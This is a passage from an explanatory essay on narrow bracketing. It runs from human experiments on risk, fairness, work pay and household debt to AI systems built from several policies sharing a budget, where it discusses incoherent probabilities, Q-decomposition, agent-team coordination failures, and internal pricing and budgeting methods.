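To test for narrow bracketing, Ellis and Freeman used the same 10-token part in several decisions, pairing it with two different parts and presenting it once alone. Someone who considers each part separately should divide the tokens the same way every time, while a broad bracketer would take account of the other part. In one comparison, 54 of the 99 participants divided the tokens identically both times. If we allow each participant one misplaced token, 44 passed all the comparisons, while random choices would pass only 0.4% of the time. With the same allowance, only 8 avoided a dominated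 total in both two-part decisions.

Another 102 students divided money between two strangers. In one part they had $16 to give away, and on average they gave $6.80 to one stranger and $9.20 to the other, which, taken alone, suggests that they didn't care much about equality. The tenth of participants whom Ellis and Freeman classified as broad bracketers all split this part $14 to $2, the most lopsided answer. In the other part they gave $12 to the stranger who received $2 here, so both strangers ended up with $14. A narrow bracketer who divided each part as equally as whole tokens allow would have given the strangers $13 and $14 in total. The broad bracketers' equal division is therefore visible only when the two parts are added.

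The third experiment removed any doubt about what participants should want. Its 101 students bought imaginary apples and oranges, and the payment in dollars was

(2/5) × (√apples + √oranges)².

In one decision, participants had 8 tokens to spend in the first part, with apples priced at 2 tokens and oranges at 1, and 24 tokens in the second, with both fruits priced at 2. The best purchase for each part considered alone is 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first and 6 of each in the second. Together, these 7 apples and 12 oranges pay $14.93. Buying 8 oranges in the first part, and 10 apples and 2 oranges in the second, gives 10 of each fruit and pays $16. Participants had a table of payments for every possible total, so they didn't need to work out the formula. Across the two-part decisions, the narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than the broad bracketers.

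In the version published in 2024, Ellis and Freeman report that 40% to 43% of participants in each experiment were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0% to 16% with broad bracketing. These tests allow for small errors but leave many people unclassified, so Ellis and Freeman also matched each person to the description that fit best, after penalizing descriptions that would fit almost any behavior. By this measure, 74% bracketed narrowly, 13% bracketed broadly, and 6% gave some weight to the total and some to each part.

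The penalty matters most for that 6%, because a person can match a mixture much more easily by chance. In the experiments on risk and on dividing money, participants could answer in about 63 million ways. Of these, 6 exactly fit narrow bracketing by someone who treats the two outcomes or strangers alike, 12 fit broad bracketing, and 35,797 fit some mixture of the two. In the shopping experiment, where the mixture can be measured directly, nobody was near the middle of the range. Most people seem to consider either only the parts or only the total.

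In later online experiments, Ellis and Freeman encouraged participants to examine both parts. More people looked at both, but few switched to broad bracketing. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen everything they needed to choose the best total and still didn't choose it. Limited attention can explain some narrow bracketing, but it doesn't explain these people's choices.

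### Fairness in tokens, money and time

People show a similar pattern when they divide two resources between others. *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2018) reports four experiments in which 1,600 online workers made 40,000 decisions about payments to pairs of strangers. In the simplest version, the strangers held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents, and each decision affected only one kind.

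Suppose one stranger has 140 small tokens and 70 large ones, and the other has 100 small and 90 large. Each holding is worth $2.80. The participant must take away 80 small tokens in total. Taking 40 from each stranger leaves each with $2.40. Taking 60 from the first and 20 from the second leaves each with 80 small tokens, but the first stranger then has $2.20 and the second $2.60. Participants equalised the tokens they could change instead of the total value in 28% to 48% of decisions, depending on the comparison.

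Exley and Kessler then worked out how much money each participant would exchange for a minute, and replaced the tokens with money and time. In the version closest to the token experiment, participants equalised money at the expense of equality in the total in 19% to 41% of decisions, and time in 41% to 66%. Many still did so when they were one of the two recipients and would have given up less by equalising the total.

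This is less clearly a mistake than the behaviour in the experiments with apples and oranges. Participants also said it was socially appropriate to equalise each component, especially time. Someone who thinks everyone should wait equally long, however rich they are, has a goal that the total value of time and money leaves out. This explanation is weaker for the tokens, since a small token is just a cent and it is hard to see why anyone would want strangers to have equal numbers of them.

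### Prices for the same work

People who work for pay have to add up their effort and their earnings. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, how much extra pay they would need to decode 15 more sequences of letters into numbers. Some workers saw the total amounts, such as 15 sequences for $6 or 30 sequences for $7. Others saw only what they would add to 15 required sequences and a fixed $2 payment, such as no more sequences for another $4 or 15 more for another $5. The required work and the fixed payment appeared at the top of the page, and adding them makes the two offers identical.

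A third group saw the same extra amounts but had no required sequences. If people ignore required work, this group should ask for the same pay as the second. The averages in one of the study's two scenarios were:

| What the workers saw | Required sequences | Extra pay needed for 15 more |
|---|---|---|
| Total work and total pay | included in the offer | $2.88 |
| Extra work and extra pay | 15 | $2.07 |
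| Extra work and extra pay | none | $2.31 |

Workers who saw the totals asked for 81 cents more than those who faced the same totals in separate pieces. Across the scenarios, the way the offer was presented changed the average amount workers asked for by 13% to 28%. The two groups that saw only extra amounts differed much less in what they asked for, although one had twice as much work to do if it accepted. Fallucchi and Kaufmann therefore reject broad bracketing but can't reject narrow bracketing.

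A fourth group saw the total work but only the extra pay. Fallucchi and Kaufmann compared this group with the others to test money and work separately, and they found that people fail to add up either one. People bracketed about as narrowly for work alone as for work and money together, though the estimate for work alone was less precise. Men and women asked for different amounts of pay but didn't differ in how narrowly they bracketed.

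Fallucchi and Kaufmann also argue that these workers weren't sensibly saving mental effort, since they only had to add 15 to 15 and $2 to an amount such as $4.50. In a follow-up experiment, they described the extra sequences as coming either before or after the required ones. The word "after" should have reminded workers that they would be tired by then. In one scenario, the average rose from $2.70 to $2.96 with "after" and to $2.72 with "before", but the evidence for these differences was weak.

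The study also explains when an experiment can detect narrow bracketing at all. Suppose a worker always charges exactly $1 a task, however many tasks they have already agreed to do. Ignoring the other tasks then makes no difference to any choice. More generally, let *M*(*X*) be the amount of money that a person values as much as a bundle *X* of goods or work. Narrow and broad bracketing lead to the same choices everywhere only if

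*M*(*X* + *Y*) = *M*(*X*) + *M*(*Y*)

for all bundles *X* and *Y*. This is the same additivity that makes some attitudes to risk safe for separate policies.

If the price of a bundle differs between choices, an outsider may be able to profit. Suppose a worker would do 15 tasks for $2 if those were the only tasks in view, but would pay $3 to reduce 30 tasks to 15. An experimenter assigns the worker 30 tasks, then makes two offers at once: do 15 additional tasks for $2.10, and pay $2.90 to cut the assigned 30 to 15. A narrow bracketer accepts both and ends up with the same 30 tasks and 80 cents less. A broad bracketer would see that refusing both is better. To profit this way, an outsider has to find a price that really changes between choices and a pair of choices that the person doesn't consider together.

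### Savings, debts and household budgets

Outside the laboratory, a household often has several accounts that share one budget. Suppose it keeps $3,000 in a savings account that pays 2% a year while owing $3,000 on a credit card that charges 20%. Over a year it earns $60 in interest and pays $600, so using the savings to clear the debt would leave it $540 better off. If one bank provides both accounts, the household is in effect lending the bank money at 2% and borrowing it back at 20%, much as the company's policies sold an engineer-hour at one price and bought it back at a higher one.

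Many households hold savings while carrying card debt, but this doesn't prove that they consider the two accounts separately. One possible reason is liquidity, or having money available when it is needed. A landlord may not accept a card, and a card company can lower a borrower's credit limit just when the borrower loses a job. In either case, a dollar of savings is worth more than a dollar of unused credit. This explains keeping a reserve for rent and emergencies, though it becomes less convincing as the savings grow.

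A household may also keep its debt near the card's limit to restrain its own spending, although this is costly. Clearing the card would free up $3,000 of credit, and a household that expects to spend it would soon have the same debt and no savings. In a couple, the person who pays the bills may even use the debt to restrain the other. Such a household can't count on leaving the card unused after clearing it, so its actual choice may not be dominated.

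Repayments on several credit cards provide a cleaner test. Gathergood and colleagues (2019) studied British borrowers with debts on more than one card. After making the minimum payments, a borrower saves the most by putting any remaining money towards the card with the highest interest rate. The borrowers instead spread their repayments roughly in proportion to what they owed on each card, regardless of the interest rates. Those with two cards put only about half of the extra money towards the more expensive one, and they did no better when more money was at stake.

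Liquidity and self-control explain this pattern poorly, because a pound repaid on either card reduces the total debt by a pound and usually frees a pound of credit. If one card charges 30% and the other 20%, putting £500 towards the 20% card wastes about £50 a year. However, people who match repayments to balances have to consider both cards to work out the proportions, even though they leave out the interest rates, so they aren't narrow bracketers in the strict sense. Their rule is closer to dividing a budget in fixed shares, which loses money whenever returns differ.

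Some household budgets work like narrow brackets. In one of the studies that Wong and Feldman repeated, people imagined being a poor student who had already spent $50 on entertainment and wanted a $30 concert ticket. Some imagined having an entertainment budget of $50 a week and being at the end of the week, while others imagined having a budget of $200 a month and being at the end of the first week. People with the monthly budget were more likely to buy the ticket, although both budgets allow about the same spending over time. Extending the budget to a year had no further effect. In research that Ellis and Freeman review, people also tended to spend money given for one purpose on that purpose, even when they could have cut their own spending on it and bought something else.

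People can also treat the money in an experiment as separate from the money in their bank accounts. Suppose an experimenter offers $100 today or $105 next month, and a participant can borrow from a bank at 1% a month. The participant should choose the $105 however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100 today, repay $101 next month and keep $4. *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?* tested choices between earlier and later payments, and made such trades easy by sending and receiving all money through instant bank transfers. The results contradicted the idea that participants use market interest rates in this way.

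Keeping budgets separate and choosing a dominated pair of gambles may have different causes. *Correlates of Narrow Bracketing* (Koch and Nafziger, 2016) found that people who made dominated choices between lotteries also tended to ignore money they had already received when deciding what risks to take. Both habits were more common among people with low cognitive reflection, who tend to accept a quick answer without checking it. Narrow goals and budgets showed no such link and seemed to be tools for self-control. So a student who refuses the concert ticket may be following a useful rule, even if a student who chooses the worse pair of gambles has made an error.

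### How far the parallel with domain policies goes

In most of these experiments, a narrow bracketer applies one set of tastes to each decision separately, which is how Ellis and Freeman define narrow bracketing. *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, a theoretical paper from 2020, also gives one person both the broad and the narrow preferences. The narrow ones arise because the person assumes some fixed result for the other decisions. At the software company, by contrast, the two policies assign different values to an engineer-hour, and would still do so if both took every decision into account.

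That limits what we can learn from the combined displays, which almost eliminated dominated choices in two of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples. The displays worked because the participants already had a preference between the totals. The company's policies would also agree on some totals, since both gain from swapping engineer-hours at a rate of 3. But swapping at 2.5 would be better for security and worse for features. Even if the policies were shown both results, the company would still need to decide how much each goal matters before it could choose.

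Ellis and Freeman's test also needs a change before we can use it on a decomposed agent. It checks whether one set of preferences explains the choices in every part. The security and features policies could choose differently from the same menu of hours in different decisions. The agent would then fail the test for narrow bracketing even though each policy was consistent. We would have to test each policy's choices separately and then check whether their total was dominated.

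The closest human parallels to policies with different goals are budgets that people use to control themselves or to restrain a partner, because the parts of the person or household also have different goals. The evidence of waste is weaker in these cases, since the budget may achieve something that the measured total omits. The clearest losses come from choices involving lotteries and imaginary fruit, where everyone agrees on what counts as better and only the framing differs.

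People can also change how they group their decisions. Participants chose a dominated pair when they saw two separate decisions, but similar participants avoided it when they saw a single combined decision. The workers in Fallucchi and Kaufmann's experiment asked for more pay when the offer showed them the total work and pay. In a decomposed agent, the designers decide which decisions belong to each domain. A shopper who notices that oranges are cheaper in the first part can buy more of them there and fewer in the second, but a policy that controls only the second part can't shift purchases to the first, even if it knows both prices.

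## AI systems built from several policies

Designers split AI systems into parts because a small model costs less to run than a large one, a specialist may do better in its own field, and several agents can work at once. Most of these systems use language models, which are programs that read and produce text. Users usually pay for them by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Even when several parts make the decisions, the tokens are often charged to one account.

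In one common design, a router sends each task to one of several specialist models. In *MeterRouter* (2026), the router gives each agent a role, such as programmer or analyst, and picks a model for it. The agents share one budget, which the user sets for the whole job, and the system tracks how much money is left before each agent starts. Each agent receives only its own task and what earlier agents pass on, so it has no information about what the money could achieve later in the job.

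In another design, a planner breaks a job into pieces, calls tools or other models for each piece, and combines the answers into one result. The pieces share the planner's budget, but each tool receives only its own request, with no information about closely related questions sent to other tools. The planner could divide the budget itself, though *ZEBRA* (2026) uses a separate optimisation program for that step.

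A team of agents can also share a budget of money or computing time while each follows its own instructions. The agents can't see each other's tasks or reasoning unless someone sends a message, and short messages may not be enough. In legal problems from *TeamGym* (2026), where each agent held part of the information, increasing the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens raised the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

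Finally, a single model can behave like several domain policies. It may handle security in one conversation and features in another, spending from the same bank account in both, with no record in either conversation of its choices in the other. If the model's preferences shift with the wording or its role, its exchange rates may differ between the conversations.

### Probabilities that do not fit together

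Kotawala provides the most direct test of whether consistent parts make a consistent whole, though for beliefs and not for spending. Write the components' probabilities as a list *p*₁, …, *pₘ*, with one number for each claim. Let *M* be the set of all lists that obey the laws of probability, given how the claims are linked. The distance from joint coherence is then

*ε* = the smallest value of √((*p*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*pₘ* − *rₘ*)²) for any list *r* in *M*.

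In the election example, the two components give 0.6 and 0.6, and *M* contains all pairs that add up to 1. The nearest such pair is 0.5 and 0.5, so the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. An outsider can make a sure profit whenever the distance is above zero, by the no-arbitrage theorem.

The mismatch can be much larger. In one of Kotawala's trials, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest American AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from a particular sector. None of them knew that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their estimates added up to 2.5 instead of 1, about 0.75 away from the nearest consistent list.

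Kotawala proves that consistent components guarantee a consistent whole only if no logical link connects claims in different components. To measure how often such links lead to inconsistency, Kotawala took 469 sets of linked claims and randomly assigned each claim to one of four language models. Each set was assigned four times, which gave 1,876 groups. Each model's answers had first been corrected to be consistent across the whole set, so any remaining inconsistency came from mixing the models.

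| How the claims are linked | Groups with a positive distance |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| One claim is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One claim is "A or B" | 43% |
| One claim is "A and B" | 33% |

Some logical links between chances leave room for disagreement. For example, the chance of "A and B" can take a range of values for given chances of A and B. But the chances of a full list of mutually exclusive outcomes must add up to exactly 1, so almost any disagreement makes the total wrong.

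Using one model throughout doesn't remove the problem. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained. Stronger models reduced the average distance from 0.118 to 0.072 on the groups where exactly one outcome happens, but 97.8% of those groups were still inconsistent.

Kotawala measured the loss by simulating 1,770 bets on claims whose outcomes later became known. The agent divided a fixed stake in proportion to its probabilities, and its score was the natural logarithm of the share it had placed on the winning outcome. Uncorrected probabilities scored an average of 0.115 nats (natural-log units) per bet lower than corrected ones, equivalent to placing about 11% less on the winning outcome. The half of the bets with the smallest distances lost nothing measurable, while the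 quarter with the largest distances lost 0.221 nats per bet.

The average counts bets with no single winner as zero. On the 1,252 bets with one winner, the loss was 0.168 nats, but it shrank to 0.006 when the betting rule corrected the inconsistent probabilities. A loss that small could be due to chance. Joint incoherence therefore did little harm when another step corrected it before the agent bet. The 0.115 loss came from dividing the stake badly. It was not a sure loss, because the agent never bought every ticket at its own prices.

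### Three fixes that failed and one that worked

Kotawala tried three ways to make the language models fix the problem themselves. One was to give each specialist search results about its question. This raised the average distance from 0.260 to 0.283, perhaps because the results added information about a specialist's own claim but not about the others' answers.

Telling the specialists that their claims formed a complete list of outcomes worked better and reduced the average distance to 0.066, but 53% of the groups still had a distance above 0.05. In a larger set of 100 groups, asking another language model to reconcile the answers reduced the average from 0.214 to 0.028, but 15 groups stayed above 0.05 and 7 got worse.

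Replacing the probabilities with the nearest consistent list worked. When the list covers every possible outcome, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each probability so that the total is 1. The correction takes about a millisecond and no further calls to a model.

The correction can also make the probabilities more accurate. If the true chances in the election are 0.7 for the Republican and 0.3 for the opponent, the original estimates have a total squared error of 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The corrected estimates of 0.5 and 0.5 have an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The error falls by 0.02, which is the squared distance between the original and corrected estimates, and it always falls by at least that squared distance if the true chances are consistent. A single estimate can still get worse, as the Republican's does here when it moves from 0.6 to 0.5.

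As Kotawala acknowledges, the comparison favours the correction because the program receives the links between claims as explicit equations, while the language models have to infer them from text. When the links are hard to find in a long conversation, someone has to extract them before the program can use them. A capable planner that could repeatedly question the specialists produced no inconsistent results in 200 trials without the equations, but it needed nearly seven calls per claim instead of one.

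Checking only a few claims at a time can miss an inconsistency, just as comparing policies two at a time can miss a way to profit from them. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that when a model learns to be coherent on groups of claims of a certain size, its coherence will carry over to new groups of that size but not to larger ones.

### What carries over to spending

The diagnosis also applies to domain policies that share a budget. A test has to take account of what links the policies. The budget links the software company's two uses of an engineer-hour, just as logic links the claims about the election. We can measure the company's disagreement in the same way, as the distance from its exchange rates, 4 and 2, to the nearest equal pair, 3 and 3, which is √2.

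The correction is harder to apply to the company's two rates because, unlike two different estimates of one election, they can both be right. If the company told both policies to trade at 3, an outsider could no longer profit from the gap between the rates, but the equal division would remain dominated until the company moved the engineer-hours.

### Learners that each expect to control the future

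How much a policy values an unspent hour depends on which policy it assumes will use that hour later. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied this problem in 2003 in a reinforcement learning design called Q-decomposition. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The Q-value of an action is the total reward a learner expects after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. In Q-decomposition, several learners pursue separate rewards. Each reports a Q-value for every available action to an arbiter, which adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

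Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example of how this can fail, which we can restate for the software company. The company has one spare engineer-hour. It can use the hour today for a patch worth 1 to security or a function worth 1 to features, or it can wait until tomorrow, when either would be worth 0.9. If each learner assumes that it will control the hour tomorrow, they report these values:

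| Action today | Security | Features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the patch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Build the function | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbiter waits. Tomorrow it faces the same table and waits again, so the hour never gets used. Both learners have counted on the same hour, and the arbiter has added their two plans together although only one of them can happen. In general, if *Qⱼ*(*a*) is learner *j*'s value for action *a*, then

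Σⱼ maxₐ *Qⱼ*(*a*) ≥ maxₐ Σⱼ *Qⱼ*(*a*).

On the left side, each learner chooses its own preferred action, while on the right side all the learners must share one. Learners that each assume they will control future actions report the left side, but the arbiter can achieve only the right side.

The remedy is for each learner to evaluate the policy the arbiter actually follows. If the arbiter would write the patch tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.9 to security and nothing to features. That total is less than the value of 1 from acting today, so the arbiter acts today. Russell and Zimdars showed that learners trained this way, with the Sarsa algorithm, lead the arbiter to the best overall policy. Standard Q-learning, which assumes each learner will take its own best action next, can lead the arbiter to a worse policy.

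Applying this result to domain policies requires strong assumptions. Adding up the values makes sense only if the learners score their goals on a common scale. Laroche and colleagues also point out that Russell and Zimdars didn't allow learners to work from only part of the situation, as domain policies normally do.

Laroche and colleagues tested several kinds of learner in a simple maze game, where a player gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. Learners that assumed they would control all later moves could leave the player stuck against a wall. With three fruits in different directions, a step towards one took the player away from the other two, so staying put had a higher total value than any move. Learners that assumed later moves would be random avoided this trap, but they kept too far from the ghosts to collect nearby fruit. Learners that predicted the arbiter's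 choices scored well even with a partial view of the game, although the proof that they reach the best policy requires a full view.

They also proved that a system can't get stuck in this way if no action ever leaves any learner worse off than losing a turn would. Some scheduling problems meet this condition. Problems with a budget that can run out generally don't, because an hour spent on features is no longer available for security, while a lost turn only delays when security can use it.

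*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) addresses a similar difficulty in programs built from subroutines. A subroutine that ignores the value of the situation it leaves behind may act badly, for example by using up computing time that the next subroutine needs in order to finish its own task. Calculating that value can take a lot of computation because it depends on everything that happens afterwards. The paper's method builds it up from values at higher levels of the program.

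### Agents that share a budget

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested teams of language-model agents in 77 scenarios where several people's requests competed for one resource. In some runs, a single coordinator served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings, with messages allowed:

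| Setting | Shared resource | Measure | One agent for all | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing jobs | Token budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Testing machines and time | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

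In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. When one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did.

The computing jobs are closest to the software company's problem. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Without messages, the Opus 5 team achieved 7% of the best possible value. Larger teams did worse, and Paliskara and colleagues link their low scores especially to tokens spent on work that never finished. Many agents also did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

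These agents served different people, so a lower total doesn't prove that the result was dominated, because some users may have done better under the team than under the coordinator. But tokens used on unfinished jobs help nobody, so at least part of the loss could probably have been avoided without making any user worse off.

The teams seemed to lack a common set of priorities. In the software release, the coordinator handled a more valuable change before a less valuable one in at least 97% of pairs, while the teams did so in 19% to 49%. When Opus 5 agents learned the release manager's order of priorities, they did about as well without a leader as with one, and slightly better than the original coordinator. This fits the rule that an undominated plan must use the same set of weights for every decision.

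Other failures had little to do with weights. At the clinic, when callers revealed the facts about an urgent case a few at a time, Opus 5 teams often failed to book the patient even though at least one agent had every fact by the end. Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day, together with two other rules, raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. In the personal-assistant setting, the agent placing the order had usually been sent the special request but often hadn't received it in time. Blocking the order until that agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the change.

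Identical policies can also waste a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents read the same record and tried to complete eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed 6 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Agents requested option A almost equally often with different numbers (158 out of 216) and with a common number (160 out of 216), so the difference must have come from how the requests were spread across groups. Agents that reason alike from the same information tend to make the same choice, even when the group would do better if their choices differed.

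### Whether one model keeps one exchange rate

A single model's preferences can shift even when the model isn't divided into parts. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, offered models a safe and a risky option and described the results as either gains or losses. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the results were described as losses. The same combination of attitudes leads people to choose the dominated pair of gambles. The effect was smaller when the models first read two cards of information, though a change in the prompt's format may explain part of the reduction.

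In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. They chose one option in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with the other. If a company's security and features teams word their requests differently, the company could therefore get different policies from one model.

A test of narrow bracketing must add up the results of several choices, which neither experiment did. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, because one of their six questions about preferences is on narrow framing. They asked twelve models from 2023 and 2024 each question 100 times. Among the four leading models, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the typical human answer to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three.

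These results are weak evidence about bracketing. The models are old, and for questions with several scenarios the prompt included an instruction to treat each scenario as completely separate. A model that follows this instruction will bracket narrowly whether or not it would do so without the instruction.

Other researchers have tested consistency in several domains, but one domain at a time. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its choices within each domain were almost perfectly consistent, and more consistent than people's. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted separate utility functions to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices.

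High scores of this kind show that a model's preferences are coherent within each domain. They don't establish an exchange rate between domains, because each utility function has its own scale. A model could rank countries consistently and animals consistently while paying very different amounts for the same thing in the two settings.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) uses dollars as a common scale to test whether one value per item can explain both a model's answers about single items and its choices between pairs of offers. As the title states, the answers are inconsistent. This is evidence that the dollar values a model assigns can change with the form of the question, even when the items and the user's stated preferences stay the same.

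Researchers have also calculated sure profits against individual models. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 linked forecasting questions to GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 combinations of a stock and a day. The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked and reached one cent in only 6 of the 100 combinations. *Revealed Rationality* cites 2025 work in which Chadwick and colleagues built money pumps against models with circular preferences. In those cases the fault lay within one set of preferences, like the pizza eater's.

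*Revealed Rationality* recommends testing a model's consistency within a single role, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. It cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made its budget choices much less consistent. Different answers may be harmless when a model only plays characters, but when the roles share one budget, the differences can cost money, and tests within a single role will miss them.

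No published experiment appears to have run a money pump across the domains of one AI system. Such a test would first have to show that each domain's policy is consistent by itself, then offer the policies opposite trades in the same two resources, with both trades drawing on one budget. Repeating the offers with both trades visible in a single prompt would show whether any loss came from deciding on the trades separately.

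## Ways to coordinate the policies and what they cost

Some separate policies need no coordination. Suppose the software company could rent any number of computing hours for $500 each. As before, *x* hours of security work bring in 6√*x* thousand dollars and *y* hours of feature work bring in 8√*y* thousand. Under the security policy, the company would rent hours until the last one brought in only $500, which happens at 36 hours. Under the features policy, it would stop at 64. Neither policy has to take account of the other, because an hour rented for security takes nothing away from features.

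A limit on hours does no harm if the policies never reach it. A company with 200 hours doesn't need to divide them between two policies if neither can use more than 80. But the values must also add up across domains, which is Fallucchi and Kaufmann's condition for bracketing to make no difference. If both decisions involve the same goods, this usually means that each good must have a constant value. The condition is weaker when each domain has its own goods. If one decision settles all of a person's work and another all their food, the tenth hour of work can be more tiring than the first and the tenth meal less enjoyable. Work and food must still not affect each other's value, and an extra dollar must always be worth the same.

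### A common price

If the company owns exactly 100 computing hours and can't rent more, it can imitate the rental market by charging its policies an internal price. Each policy requests hours until its marginal return falls to the price. At a price of *p* thousand dollars an hour, the security policy requests 9/*p*² hours and the features policy 16/*p*², or 25/*p*² in total.

| Price per hour | Security requests | Features requests | Total |
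|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| $400 | 56.25 | 100 | 156.25 |
| $500 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

At $1,000 most of the hours would go unused, so the company lowers the price. At $400 the requests exceed the budget, so it raises the price. At $500 the requests use exactly 100 hours, in the same 36/64 division that we found earlier by comparing both return curves. Nobody has to see both curves this time, because each policy's request depends only on the price and its own returns, and whoever sets the price needs only the total number of hours requested.

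The price may not settle if each change is too large. Suppose the company starts at $400 and adds $1 for every hour of excess demand. The price rises to about $456, $476 and $487, and settles near $500. If the company adds $10 for every hour, the price jumps to $963, falls to $232 and then rises to about $3,860. The requests also have to stay provisional until the price settles, because granting them at $400 would commit the company to 56 hours it doesn't have.

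When decisions can't wait, the company has to use a price based on past experience. *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2018) describes a method in which each part of a system chooses for itself at every step, after observing a price computed from past information. Over *T* steps, the total overspending and the total shortfall from the best fixed plan both grow no faster than in proportion to √*T*. With 100 times as many steps, the bounds on these totals grow about tenfold, so the bounds on the average error per step fall to about a tenth. The system can still overspend while the price is adjusting, which is a serious drawback if the limit on hours is strict.

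Prices also help with planning problems that are too large to solve exactly. Lagrangian relaxation replaces a shared limit with a charge for using the resource. *Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes with Imperfect Information* (Salemi Parizi and Ghate, 2019) reports that this method has worked well as an approximation in numerical experiments.

A common price requires measuring benefits on a common scale, which here is revenue. If security were measured in prevented breaches and features in new users, the company would first have to decide how much each was worth.

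As with Robert's last $10 million, prices can fail when projects are indivisible. Suppose security has one project that takes 50 hours and brings in $60,000, or $1,200 an hour, and features has one that takes 80 hours and brings in $80,000, or $1,000 an hour. At a price below $1,000 an hour, both policies request their projects, which together need 130 hours when only 100 are available. Between $1,000 and $1,200, only security requests its project, and 50 hours go unused. The best plan is to run the features project alone, but no price produces it, because any price low enough for features is also low enough for security. If the company follows the price, it brings in a quarter less revenue than it would under the best plan.

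The price still limits the loss. At $1,000 an hour, the 50 idle hours are worth at most $50,000, so no plan can bring in more than $110,000. If no project took more than 2 hours, the company could approve projects in order of return per hour until the next one didn't fit. It would leave fewer than 2 hours idle, so it would lose less than the price of 2 hours.

### Budgets set in advance

The company could instead set aside a fixed number of hours for each policy and use that policy to allocate them. Economists call this two-stage budgeting. A household, for example, first divides its income among groups such as food and housing, then decides what to buy within each group. Robert Strotz described the idea in 1957, and in 1959 W. M. Gorman worked out when it gives the same result as planning all spending at once.

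Choosing well within a group requires separability, meaning that the ranking of options in one group doesn't depend on choices in the others. Security work can easily break this condition. An audit of payment code is valuable if the company builds a payment system and worthless if it doesn't, so a policy based only on its own budget can't rank the audit against other work. Similarly, *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) notes that when a consumer pays full attention to everything, changes elsewhere leave their entertainment spending unchanged only if utility is separable.

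Setting the totals is harder, because the company has to do it before it knows what each policy will buy. Gorman identified one case in which this is possible, where doubling a group's budget would double every purchase in it. Suppose security's output is the square root of the product of the number of scans and the number of code reviews, and a scan costs $1 and a review $4. The cheapest way to produce one unit is with two scans and half a review, and the cost is $4 per unit at any scale. The company can then compare that figure with the cost of a unit of features. But if a small security budget would go entirely on scans and a larger one would also pay for reviews, the cost of a unit of security depends on the budget the company is still trying to set.

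The company can get around this by asking each policy what it could achieve with every possible budget. Boutilier and Lu, in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply this idea to online advertising. An advertiser has one budget and many customers, and each ad changes the chance that a customer moves closer to buying. They model each customer as a Markov decision process, in which an action affects both the immediate reward and the chances of each later situation. The processes are weakly coupled, which means that only the budget links them. Their method has three steps:

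1. For each situation a customer could be in, calculate the highest expected value that the advertiser can get from each possible budget.
2. Divide each of these curves into straight pieces, and find the gain per dollar on each piece.
3. Pay for the piece with the highest gain per dollar, then the next highest, and continue until the money runs out.

Because every curve has diminishing returns, a more valuable piece never comes after a less valuable one, so this procedure finds the best division. If the software company handed out its 100 hours in blocks of ten by the same rule, security would get 40 hours and features 60, bringing in $99,900 in total, about $100 less than the best division. This method needs much longer reports from the policies than a common price does, but no repeated rounds of adjustment.

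Boutilier and Lu get smooth curves from ads that come in fixed sizes by letting the advertiser randomise. Doing the same with the two indivisible projects would keep the company within budget only on average. If it always ran the security project and gave the features project a 5/8 chance of going ahead, average use would be 50 + (5/8 × 80) = 100 hours, and average revenue would be $110,000. But whenever the features project went ahead, the company would need 130 hours.

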